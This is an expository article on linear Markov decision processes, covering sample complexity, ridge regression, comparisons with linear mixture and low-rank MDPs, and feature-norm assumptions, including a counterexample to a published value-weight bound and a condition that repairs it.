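# Linear Markov decision processes: feature normalisation, realisability and incomplete data coverage

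## Background: decision processes, value functions and ways of obtaining data

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well in an environment whose rules it does not know, from data on the outcomes of earlier actions. Theorists usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent in a state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a random next state whose distribution depends only on that state and action. A linear MDP is an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of d numerical features. The model is useful because d may be small even when there are infinitely many states, and the amount of data a learner needs can depend on d instead of the number of states. Much of the research on linear MDPs concerns how strong the linearity assumption has to be, and what a learner can still guarantee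 when its data miss some directions of the feature space.

### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

In a finite-horizon MDP, each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. There are S states and A actions. At step h the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). The subscript h indicates that rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step. In a medical example from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the state is a patient's condition and the action is a choice of medication. A policy π specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at each step and state.

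Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value Vₕ^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end of the episode when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value Qₕ^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a, whatever π prescribes, and follows π afterwards. Both lie between 0 and H. The Bellman equation ties each step to the one after it:

Qₕ^π(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)], where s′ is drawn from Pₕ(· | s, a),

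with Vₕ^π(s) equal to the action value of whatever π does in s, and all values equal to zero after step H. For the optimal values, written V⋆ and Q⋆, the equation keeps its form, except that the agent takes the best action: Vₕ⋆(s) = maxₐ Qₕ⋆(s, a). Some single policy attains these values in every state at once, and an agent that knows Q⋆ can follow it by picking the action with the largest Q⋆ at each step.

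An agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities can compute the optimal policy by working backwards from the last step. Suppose H = 2, and at the second step one state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. At the first step, action a gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to the rewarding state with probability 0.5, while action b gives no reward and leads there with probability 0.9. The action values are 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for a and 0.9 for b, so b is better although its immediate reward is lower.

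Other problems have no natural end. The discounted MDP handles these with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Rewards and transitions no longer depend on the step, and the Bellman optimality equation becomes

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′)].

Values now lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The upper limit is the effective horizon, the time scale on which future rewards still matter, and it takes the place of H. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. There is no last step to work backwards from, but an agent that knows the model can start from any guess for Q⋆ and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. Each application shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous value, so the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the initial error. The number of rounds needed is therefore about the effective horizon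 times a logarithm of the accuracy, and it does not depend on the number of states.

### The cost of learning without structure

A learner does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate what it needs from samples. In the tabular setting, where the learner treats each state-action pair as a separate case, the reference point is a requirement of order

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

sampled transitions, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose value is within ε of optimal from every state. The learner here may request samples from any pair it likes.

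Getting the exponent down to 3 requires bounding the variance over all steps together. Bounding each step separately gives an exponent of 4. Suppose the learner draws N next states for each pair. Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so the estimated average next value at one pair is off by about 1/((1−γ)√N). These errors accumulate over 1/(1−γ) steps to a total of 1/((1−γ)²√N), so reaching error ε this way requires 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair. Chen and colleagues show, for the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy, why fewer are enough. The calculation above assumes the next value varies as much as possible at every step, but the discounted variances along a trajectory add up to at most order 1/(1−γ)², about the most one step could contribute. Bounding their sum directly removes one factor of 1/(1−γ).

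Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved a bound of this order for estimating Q⋆, but an ε-accurate estimate of Q⋆ does not directly yield an ε-optimal policy. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the bound for policies and for every meaningful ε, whereas earlier guarantees required at least SA/(1−γ)² samples. In November 2026, Zurek and Chen, in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the last logarithmic factors for learners that fix in advance how many samples to take from each pair. They proved upper and lower bounds that agree up to constants, at SA log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) for failure probability δ. They also report gaps in the proof of a lower bound that Azar and colleagues gave in 2013 and that later papers relied on. The benchmark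 still holds because a separate lower bound from 2020, which they list, has the same dependence on S, A, γ and ε and covers learners that choose each query based on earlier answers.

For finite horizons, the corresponding number of samples is SAH⁴/ε², whereas for discounted problems it grows with the third power of the effective horizon. Li and colleagues attribute the extra factor of H to transition probabilities that can change at each step, so that the learner faces H different sets of them and needs about H³/ε² samples for each state-action pair in each set.

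Under these bounds, a learner can find a good policy in a discounted MDP with on the order of SA samples, which is too few to estimate all S²A transition probabilities well. But the requirement grows in proportion to S, and the lower bounds rule out any better algorithm for MDPs in general. With a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is one per cent of the largest possible value, the formula gives 10⁷ × 10⁶ = 10¹³ samples, before constants and logarithms. Real problems are often far larger. Jamieson's lecture slides, *Linear Function Approximation*, list Atari games, robot manipulation, where the state is continuous, and language, with vocabularies of 10⁴ to 10⁵ tokens. If the state is the text so far, ten tokens from the smaller vocabulary already make 10⁴⁰ states. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, note that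 the tabular result is sharp but does not carry over to problems where S and A are arbitrarily large or infinite. A learner in such a problem will see almost every state at most once, so it has to transfer what it learned in one state to others. For that it needs some assumption about how states resemble each other.

### Features and ridge regression

The resemblance between state-action pairs comes from a feature map φ, a known function that turns each pair into a vector of d numbers, by convention of length at most 1. The features might be polynomials in physical measurements, or the output of a neural network that was trained beforehand and then frozen. The learner approximates action values by φ(s, a)ᵀw for some weight vector w, so it has d unknowns to find per step. The tabular setting is the special case in which each pair has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all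 others, so d = SA.

The usual way to find w is ridge regression. From n observations, each with a feature vector φᵢ and a number yᵢ to predict, the learner picks the w that minimises the sum of (yᵢ − φᵢᵀw)² plus a penalty λ‖w‖², where λ > 0 keeps the solution stable when data are scarce. The minimiser is

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, with Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI.

Λ is the regularised Gram matrix, and it records which directions of feature space the data contain and how often. In reinforcement learning, yᵢ is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the observed next state. Least-squares value iteration runs the regression at step H, then at step H−1 with the new estimates, and so on down to step 1. It is a data-driven version of the backward computation above. Each regression makes sense only if the average of yᵢ is linear in φ, which the linear transition model guarantees.

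The prediction at a pair with features φ has an error that scales with √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). A small case shows what this quantity measures. Let d = 2 and λ = 1, and suppose the data consist of 99 observations with features (1, 0) and 3 with features (0, 1). Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4:

| Direction φ | φᵀΛ⁻¹φ | 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 100 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 4 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0.13 | about 7.7 |

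In the first two rows, the last column is the number of observations plus the penalty λ. An average of m noisy measurements has a standard error of σ/√m, where σ is the noise in one measurement. The regression has an error of about σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), so 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) plays the role of m. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call it the effective number of samples along φ. A table of counts could not provide the third row, because no observation has the features (1, 1)/√2. The learner still knows about as much there as it would from eight direct observations. Most of the uncertainty comes from the coordinate the learner has rarely seen.

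The penalty adds a second error because it pulls ŵ towards zero. With no data in the direction of a unit vector φ, 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) equals λ, and this count reflects only the learner's presumption that the weights are small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second error is at most √λ‖w‖ times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where w is the true weight vector. As data accumulate, both errors therefore shrink at the same rate, but the second also depends on the length of w, so theorems in this area assume bounds on the size of the unknown coefficients.

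### Three sources of data, two measures of success

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a learner to obtain data. With a generative model, or simulator, the learner can query any state-action pair any number of times and receives a random next state each time. In online learning, it interacts with the environment in episodes, where it does not choose the initial state and can reach later states only by acting. In offline learning, it has only a fixed dataset of n transitions, generated by another policy that may be unknown.

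One measure of success is sample complexity, the number of samples that a learner needs to output an ε-optimal policy with high probability. It suits all three settings, though the details vary. Guarantees with a simulator typically hold from every state, while online and offline guarantees usually concern the initial state or its distribution. The other measure, regret, belongs to online learning, where mistakes made along the way have a price. Over K episodes, with policy πₖ and initial state s₁ᵏ in episode k, it is

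Regret(K) = Σₖ [V₁⋆(s₁ᵏ) − V₁^{πₖ}(s₁ᵏ)],

the total value lost by not having played optimally from the start. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to K. Regret of order √K means that the average loss per episode tends to zero.

A regret bound yields a sample-complexity bound when the initial state is fixed or always comes from the same distribution. If the learner outputs one of its K policies at random, the expected loss of that policy is Regret(K)/K. The tabular algorithm UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration) has regret of order √(SAH³K) when K is large. Dividing by K and setting the result equal to ε gives K of order SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions, the same as with a simulator. Chen and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that exploration adds so little, although their theorem requires K of order S³AH³ before the leading term dominates. The conversion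 does not work in reverse, because an algorithm that outputs a good policy at the end may have performed badly throughout learning.

The role of exploration differs across the three settings. With a simulator, the learner does not need to explore, and in the tabular case it can simply query all pairs equally often. With features, Jamieson points to a classical result on experimental design: roughly n queries, spread over at most d(d+1)/2 well-chosen pairs, give at least n/d effective observations at every state-action pair, so d replaces SA. An online learner cannot choose pairs freely, and if it always follows the policy that looks best on the data so far, it may never return to a region where a few early samples were unlucky, even if the rewards there are high. UCB-VI therefore adds a bonus to each estimated action value that shrinks with the number of visits. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Exploration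 with linear function approximation*, gives the version for features, where the bonus is a multiple of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) and encourages the learner to explore directions it has rarely seen. The learner can ignore directions that no policy can reach, since they do not affect the value of any policy. An offline learner cannot explore at all. If its dataset lacks a direction that the optimal policy uses, no computation can recover the missing information, so a guarantee for offline learning has to include an assumption about what the data cover.

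## The linear MDP model and what it implies

Least-squares value iteration works only if the average of its regression targets is linear in φ. Those targets include estimated values of the next state, which change as data come in and whose shape is hard to predict. The linear MDP avoids this difficulty by assuming that the transition probabilities are linear in φ, which makes the average of any function of the next state linear in φ too.

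### Definition and origin

In the form that Jin and colleagues use, an MDP is linear in a known feature map φ if each step h has d signed measures μₕ = (μₕ⁽¹⁾, …, μₕ⁽ᵈ⁾) over the states and a vector θₕ of d numbers, all unknown to the learner, for which every pair (s, a) satisfies

Pₕ(· | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(·)⟩ and rₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩.

A signed measure assigns a number to each set of states, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers may be negative and need not total 1. With finitely many states, μₕ(s′) is a vector of d numbers for each state s′, and the first equation becomes

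Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) μₕ⁽ⁱ⁾(s′).

The features depend only on the current pair and the measures only on the next state. *Linear MDPs*, by Brantley and Kakade, puts this in matrix form. The one-step transition matrix, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, is the product of an SA × d matrix and a d × S matrix, so its rank is at most d. The full definition also bounds the norms of φ, μ and θ, which the next section discusses.

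Definitions differ in what they require of rewards. Yang and Wang, in their simulator paper, place no condition on them, so every action-value function is a linear combination of the reward function r and the coordinates of φ. This makes little difference to a learner that knows r, because it can append r(s, a) to φ(s, a) as one more coordinate, paired with the zero measure, and obtain a linear MDP of dimension d + 1. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead calls an MDP linear if, for every policy, the Bellman update of any linear function is also linear.

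Jin and colleagues credit the model to two older papers, but neither assumes linear transitions. Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, estimate the value function of one fixed policy, which they assume is linear in features of the state. For processes that run forever, their convergence theorem requires linearly independent feature vectors with as many coordinates as there are states. Any transition probabilities are linear in such features, so the theorem covers linear transitions only in the trivial case where d equals the number of states. Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, approximate Q⋆ by a linear function without assuming that Q⋆ is itself linear. They show that a version of Q-learning converges, and that the error of its limit is at most 1/(1−γ) times the error of a certain projection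 of Q⋆ onto the linear functions. Their assumption about the environment is that the states settle quickly into a long-run distribution under the policy that collects the data.

The two papers are precursors of the algorithms more than of the assumption. Yang and Wang cite two earlier works that are closer to the assumption. Soft state aggregation, a 1995 model by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, is a special case of the linear MDP, and a 2008 paper by Parr and colleagues examines the link between linear value functions and linear transition models. The 2019 papers by Yang and Wang and by Jin and colleagues added guarantees on how much data a learner needs, which the older work on linear approximation lacked.

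### Every policy has linear action values

The main consequence of the definition takes two lines to prove. Fix any policy π and substitute the two linear forms into the Bellman equation:

Qₕ^π(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩ + ∫ Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) ⟨φ(s, a), dμₕ(s′)⟩ = ⟨φ(s, a), wₕ^π⟩,

where wₕ^π = θₕ + ∫ Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) dμₕ(s′).

The second equality holds because φ(s, a) does not depend on s′ and can move outside the integral. With finitely many states, the integral is the sum of Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) μₕ(s′) over next states. In a discounted MDP the same argument gives w^π = θ + γ ∫ V^π(s′) dμ(s′).

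The same proof shows that, for any bounded function f of the next state, the expected value of f(s′) is ⟨φ(s, a), ∫ f dμₕ⟩, because it never uses the fact that V is the value function of a policy. Brantley and Kakade stress this point because the functions that learning algorithms use are rarely simple. An optimistic algorithm takes an estimated action value, adds an exploration bonus, caps the result at the largest possible value and maximises over actions. The resulting function is far from linear, but its expectation one step earlier is exactly linear in φ. The function that each regression in least-squares value iteration estimates is therefore linear in φ, whatever errors the later steps contain.

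The result applies only to action values. The state value Vₕ⋆(s) is a maximum of linear functions, so it usually has kinks, and policies may be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state. Jin and colleagues point out that much earlier work assumed linear policies, which is a different restriction.

### A running example

Suppose a single number x between −1 and 1 describes each state-action pair. From a pair with number x, the process moves to state a with probability (1+x)/2 and otherwise to state b. The features are φ = (1, x)/√2, and the reward is (1+x)/2. This is a linear MDP with d = 2 and

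- μ(a) = (1, 1)/√2, since ⟨φ, μ(a)⟩ = (1+x)/2;
- μ(b) = (1, −1)/√2, since ⟨φ, μ(b)⟩ = (1−x)/2;
- θ = (1, 1)/√2, since ⟨φ, θ⟩ = (1+x)/2.

The second measure is signed, with weight 1/√2 on a and −1/√2 on b. It shifts probability from b to a as x grows.

Let the next step be the last, and suppose that the only action in a has x = 1 and the only action in b has x = −1. The reward formula then gives V(a) = 1 and V(b) = 0. One step earlier,

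Q = (1+x)/2 + (1+x)/2 · 1 + (1−x)/2 · 0 = 1 + x.

The formula for the weights gives the same result. It yields w = θ + V(a)μ(a) + V(b)μ(b) = (1, 1)/√2 + (1, 1)/√2 = (√2, √2), so ⟨φ, w⟩ = ⟨φ, (√2, √2)⟩ = 1 + x.

Different next-state values change the weights, but Q is still a straight line in x. With V(a) = 0.2 and V(b) = 0.8, for instance, Q = 1 + 0.2x. A learner that knows the average target at two different values of x can use the line through them to find Q at every other x, including for state-action pairs it has never tried. If the averages are 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 0, the value at x = 1 must be 2.

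The extrapolation fails if the transitions are not linear. Suppose the process moves to a with probability x² instead, with the reward and the next values V(a) = 1 and V(b) = 0 unchanged. Then Q = (1+x)/2 + x², which is not a linear combination of 1 and x. The same two pairs now have averages of 1 and 0.5, and the line through them predicts 0 at x = 1, where the true value is 2. Adding x² as a third feature makes the MDP linear again.

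### Why the number of parameters has no limit

The transition model is much larger than the d weights that describe a policy's action values at one step, because μₕ contains d unknown numbers for every possible next state. In a problem with a million states, ten actions and d = 10, the sizes at one step are:

| Object | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Full table of transition probabilities (S²A) | 10¹³ |
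| Unknown measures μₕ (Sd) | 10⁷ |
| Weights of one action-value function (d) | 10 |

Yang and Wang note that the middle quantity grows without limit as S grows, and is infinite when there are infinitely many states. Knowing φ therefore does not reduce the transition model to a few parameters. Jin and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can use a finite sample to learn the transition distributions closely in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set.

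Changing the running example shows why learning is still possible. Replace a and b by two distributions ν₁ and ν₂ over infinitely many states, so that the next state comes from ν₁ with probability (1+x)/2 and from ν₂ otherwise. The dimension is still 2, and the learner may never see the same state twice. But it needs only the averages of V under ν₁ and ν₂ to compute Q. With m independent draws, the error of such an average is about H/√m, regardless of the number of states. V is itself estimated from the same data, however, so the averages have to be accurate for every V the algorithm might produce. Jin and colleagues handle this by keeping that class of functions small.

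A stronger assumption does bring the number of parameters down. Yang and Wang, in *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space* (2019), suppose that the learner also knows a feature vector ψ(s′) with d′ coordinates for each next state, and that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

for an unknown d × d′ matrix M. This is a linear MDP with μ(s′) = Mψ(s′), but the transition model now has only dd′ unknown numbers, and the learner can estimate all of it.

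### Tabular and simplex features

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions is linear in the tabular features, which have one coordinate per state-action pair. The measure for each coordinate is that pair's next-state distribution, and the matching entry of θ is its reward. These features have dimension SA, so using them places no restriction on the MDP but also doesn't reduce the dimension of the problem. Assuming a linear MDP is restrictive only when d is smaller than SA.

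In the second standard example, the coordinates of φ(s, a) are non-negative and add up to 1, so every feature vector lies in the probability simplex. Each μ⁽ⁱ⁾ can then be any probability distribution over states. The process behaves as if it first picked a hidden mode i with probability φᵢ(s, a) and then drew the next state from μ⁽ⁱ⁾. If φ(s, a) = (0.7, 0.3), seven in ten transitions from (s, a) come from the first mode on average. Soft state aggregation has this form. The weight wᵢ is the reward attached to mode i plus the average next value under μ⁽ⁱ⁾, and Q(s, a) is the average of the wᵢ, weighted by φᵢ(s, a).

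The running example fits this pattern after a change of coordinates. With features ((1+x)/2, (1−x)/2), the modes are "go to a" and "go to b", the mode values are 2 and 0, and Q is again 1 + x. Not every linear MDP allows such a change without a higher dimension, as this process with four state-action pairs and four possible next states shows:

| Pair | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
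| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | (−1, 1, 1) |

The fourth row of probabilities equals the second plus the third minus the first, so three dimensions are enough for a linear MDP. A mixture of hidden modes needs four, because no mode can produce more than one of these transitions: pair 1 to s₁, pair 2 to s₃, pair 3 to s₂ and pair 4 to s₄. For example, a mode that produced the first two would sometimes send pair 1 to s₃, which never happens. The other combinations fail in the same way. The linear MDP is more general than a mixture because it allows negative coefficients, as long as the resulting probabilities are valid.

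### The hidden restriction on features

That last condition limits which feature maps can satisfy the definition at all. The probabilities from each pair must add up to 1 and none may be negative. Jin and colleagues write this as two requirements on every pair:

φ(s, a)ᵀμₕ(𝒮) = 1, and φ(s, a)ᵀμₕ(B) ≥ 0 for every measurable set B of states,

where 𝒮 is the set of all states. The vector μₕ(𝒮) is the same for all pairs, so the first requirement places every feature vector on one hyperplane, a flat set of dimension d − 1 that does not pass through the origin. In the running example μ(𝒮) = μ(a) + μ(b) = (√2, 0), and the hyperplane is the vertical line on which the first coordinate equals 1/√2.

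This rules out many feature maps that look harmless:

- No pair can have the zero vector as its features, because its transition probabilities would add up to 0.
- Two pairs cannot have features that point the same way but differ in length, such as φ and 2φ. If the probabilities from the first add up to 1, those from the second add up to 2.
- The single feature φ = x fails as soon as x takes two different values, and φ = (x, x²) fails once x takes three, because no fixed combination αx + βx² equals 1 at all three.
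- Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 can turn a valid map into an invalid one. In the running example it gives (1, x)/√(1+x²), and the requirement becomes α + βx = √(1+x²), which a straight line can meet at no more than two values of x.

A constant feature coordinate satisfies the first requirement, since μ(𝒮) can then be zero in every other coordinate. It does not guarantee that the transitions are linear in the features. For example, if the features are (1, x) and the process moves to state a with probability x², that probability is not linear in the features.

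The second requirement confines the features to part of the hyperplane. In the running example, the sets {a} and {b} give 1 + x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, so x must lie between −1 and 1. At x = 2, the probability of moving to b would be −1/2. If x could be any real number, no transition probability could depend on it, because a straight line with non-zero slope drops below zero somewhere.

The restriction also affects lower bounds. In a linear bandit, which is the case H = 1, the reward is linear in φ and the next state doesn't matter, so the features may point in any direction. Jin and colleagues observe that the standard hard examples for linear bandits rely on this freedom. When H is 2 or more, those examples violate the two requirements, so the bandit lower bound of order d√T over T rounds does not carry over directly.

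### Linear mixture and low-rank MDPs

Two other models have similar names. In a linear mixture MDP, the learner knows a feature vector for each transition triple and has to find a single vector of d weights. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) defines the model by P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨α, φ(s′ | s, a)⟩, where α is the unknown weight vector, written θ in the paper. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020), the components of φ are d known transition models, and α holds the weights for combining them. Zhang and Sinclair do not require each component to be a valid transition model.

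One motivating case is inventory planning for a new product. Suppose a retailer has one simulator for high demand and another for low demand, and the true dynamics are a mixture of the two with weights 0.3 and 0.7. The unknown vector is α = (0.3, 0.7), regardless of the number of stock levels. In the simplex version of the linear MDP, by contrast, the learner knows the weights for each state-action pair and has to learn about the components.

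*Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) gives the expected next value in a linear mixture MDP as ⟨φ_V(s, a), α⟩, where φ_V(s, a) is the sum of φ(s′ | s, a)V(s′) over next states. If the average next value for some stock level and order is 10 under the first simulator and 4 under the second, then φ_V = (10, 4) and the expected next value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. The regression features therefore change with V while α stays the same, whereas in a linear MDP the features are fixed and the weights change with V.

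Neither model contains the other at a comparable dimension. A linear mixture MDP with d = 1 can have any transition matrix that the learner knows, including one of rank S, for which a linear MDP would need at least S features. Conversely, two unknown distributions over a million states can define a linear MDP with d = 2, but a linear mixture MDP may need a parameter for nearly every state. For a tabular MDP with unknown transitions, Zhang and Sinclair's construction uses d = S²A, while a linear MDP uses d = SA. The model with the unknown matrix M belongs to both families, since the products φᵢ(s, a)ψⱼ(s′) are known features of (s, a, s′) and the entries of M are the weights.

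A low-rank MDP has the same factorisation as a linear MDP, P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩, but the learner does not know φ. Suppose that in the running example the learner sees a photograph of a lever for each pair, and x is the lever's position. The transition matrix still has rank 2, but the learner has to work out how to get x from the image before it can run a regression on (1, x). *FLAMBE* (2020) treats this as a representation learning problem. Usage of the name varies, and Krishnamurthy puts the definition with known features under the heading "Linear/Low rank MDP".

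| Model | P(s′ given s, a) | Learner knows | Learner does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ | φ | μ, with d numbers per state |
| Linear mixture MDP | ⟨α, φ(s′ given s, a)⟩ | φ for every triple | α, with d numbers in all |
| Low-rank MDP | ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ | that a factorisation of rank d exists | φ and μ |

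## Feature normalisation: what the norm bounds do and when they cost nothing

The definition of a linear MDP does not fix the scale of the features. Multiplying φ by a constant c > 0 and dividing μ and θ by c leaves every reward and transition probability unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix M, the features Mφ describe the same process as φ, with coefficients M⁻ᵀμ and M⁻ᵀθ. The scale does affect ridge regression, because the penalty λ‖w‖² depends on the length of the weight vector. Multiplying the features by c with λ fixed is equivalent to changing λ to λ/c² with the original features. A theorem that fixes λ = 1 therefore needs a convention for the length of the features.

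The usual convention is that, for every pair and every step,

‖φ(s, a)‖ ≤ 1, ‖μₕ(𝒮)‖ ≤ √d and ‖θₕ‖ ≤ √d,

where 𝒮 is the set of all states and the norm is Euclidean length. Jin and colleagues impose these bounds "without loss of generality", and later papers such as *Unsupervised Behavior Extraction via Random Intent Priors* (2023) repeat both the bounds and the phrase. The limit √d comes from the tabular case, as *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) explains. Tabular features have length 1, and μ(𝒮) is a vector of d = SA ones, whose length is √d. The vector θ lists the rewards, so it too has length √d if every reward is 1.

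### Where the bounds enter a proof

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, which a later section describes in full, is least-squares value iteration with an exploration bonus of β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Its proof uses the norm bounds in four places.

The first is a limit on the weights of value functions. A policy's action values have weights w = θ + ∫V dμ, where V is the policy's state value at the next step. Since V is at most H, Jin and colleagues bound the integral by H√d and conclude that ‖w‖ ≤ √d + H√d ≤ 2H√d.

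Since ‖w‖ ≤ 2H√d, the error from the ridge penalty, which is at most √λ‖w‖√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), is at most 2H√(λd)√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). A second error of this size appears because the regression uses the algorithm's own estimate V̂ of the next value, and controlling it requires a bound on the norm of ∫(V̂ − V) dμ. Bounding the weights of actual policies would not be enough, since V̂ need not be the value function of any policy. The noise in the data contributes a larger error, of order dH√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) up to logarithms. With λ = 1, this exceeds the order of the other two errors by a factor of √d, so weights as long as dH would leave the order of β unchanged.

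The third use concerns the fact that V̂ comes from the same data as the regression. Standard concentration inequalities apply to a function that someone fixed before seeing the data. Jin and colleagues construct a finite set of functions with the property that every V̂ the algorithm could produce is within ε of a member, and they apply the inequality to all members at once. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number. Its logarithm is at most

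d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d B²/(λε²)),

where L limits the length of the learned weights and B limits β. The bound ‖φ‖ ≤ 1 matters here because it ensures that a small change in the weights or in Λ makes only a small change in V̂. The value of L does not depend on μ at all: after k episodes the learned weights have length at most 2H√(dk/λ), simply because the regression targets are bounded.

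Feature length enters this expression only inside the logarithms. With d = 10, H = 20, λ = 1, 10,000 episodes, ε = 0.02 and B = dH, the expression is about 2,300. Features a hundred times as long would raise it to about 3,300. The noise part of β grows with the square root of the expression, so it would rise by about a fifth.

Finally, the regret bound adds up the bonuses over all episodes. At each step h, Jin and colleagues show that

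Σₖ φₖᵀΛₖ⁻¹φₖ ≤ 2d log((λ + K)/λ),

where φₖ is the feature vector in episode k and Λₖ is the Gram matrix just before it. The sum grows slowly because each visit to a direction reduces the uncertainty of later visits. In one dimension, with φ = 1 and λ = 1, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 10,000 of them add up to only 9.8. The proof uses ‖φ‖ ≤ 1 and λ ≥ 1 to keep every term at or below 1, and ‖φ‖ ≤ 1 again to limit how fast Λ can grow. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the square roots by √(2dK log((λ + K)/λ)), which gives regret of order √K.

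### Why a bound on μ(𝒮) is too weak

The step from ‖μ(𝒮)‖ ≤ √d to ‖∫V dμ‖ ≤ H√d is correct if all the measures are nonnegative, because each coordinate of the integral then lies between 0 and H times the same coordinate of μ(𝒮). This covers tabular features, and simplex features whose measures are probability distributions. But the definition allows signed measures, whose positive and negative parts can cancel in μ(𝒮) without cancelling in the integral, since V may be large on one part and small on the other.

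The running example shows how large the difference can be. Let the reward at this step be zero, so that θ = 0, and shrink the second feature by a factor ε:

φ = (1, εx)/√2, μ(a) = (1, 1/ε)/√2, μ(b) = (1, −1/ε)/√2.

The process still moves to a with probability (1+x)/2 and otherwise to b. The sum μ(a) + μ(b) is (√2, 0), which has length exactly √d, so the example satisfies all the usual bounds for every ε between 0 and 1. But the function that equals 1 in a and 0 in b has integral μ(a), which is about (0.71, 70.7) for ε = 0.01. The length of this vector grows without limit as ε tends to zero.

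The bound on μ(𝒮) keeps every feature vector at least 1/√d long, because ⟨φ, μ(𝒮)⟩ = 1 for every state-action pair. This rules out shrinking all the features together, but still allows one coordinate to shrink. If the reward depended on x, the problem would show up in θ, whose second coordinate would have to be proportional to 1/ε.

For the same reason, the two-dimensional example does not yet contradict the limit 2H√d. Rewards of 1 in a and 0 in b at the next step would themselves need a long θ. One more coordinate removes this obstacle. Let H = 2, and use these features:

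| Pair | φ |
|---|---|
| First-step pair with number x | (1, εx, 0)/√2 |
| The pair in a | (1, 0, 1)/√2 |
| The pair in b | (1, 0, −1)/√2 |

The lemma on value weights is false as Jin and colleagues state it. One counterexample has μ(a) = (1, 1/ε, 0)/√2 and μ(b) = (1, −1/ε, 0)/√2 at both steps, with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = (1, 0, 1)/√2. All the usual bounds hold, and the second-step rewards are 1 in a and 0 in b. The weights at the first step equal μ(a), so their length is 70.7 when ε = 0.01, whereas the lemma's bound, 2H√d, is about 6.9.

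Ridge regression can predict poorly when the weights it must learn are long. Suppose the learner has 1,000 noiseless first-step observations, half at x = 1, where the average target is 1, and half at x = −1, where it is 0. With λ = 1 and the original features (1, x)/√2, ridge regression predicts 0.998 at x = 1. When the second feature is scaled by ε = 0.01, it predicts 0.52. The data then add only 0.05 to that feature's entry in Λ, while the penalty adds 1. This shrinks the feature's weight to about 5% of its correct value, so the learner predicts about one half at every x.

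### Conditions that close the gap

A condition on every bounded function repairs the lemma. Krishnamurthy requires that

‖∫f dμ‖ ≤ √d for every function f of the next state with |f| ≤ 1.

Any function with values between 0 and H then has an integral of length at most H√d, as the proof requires for both V and V̂. The original features (1, x)/√2 satisfy this condition exactly, because the squared length of f(a)μ(a) + f(b)μ(b) is f(a)² + f(b)², which is at most d = 2. The condition correctly fails when ε = 0.01.

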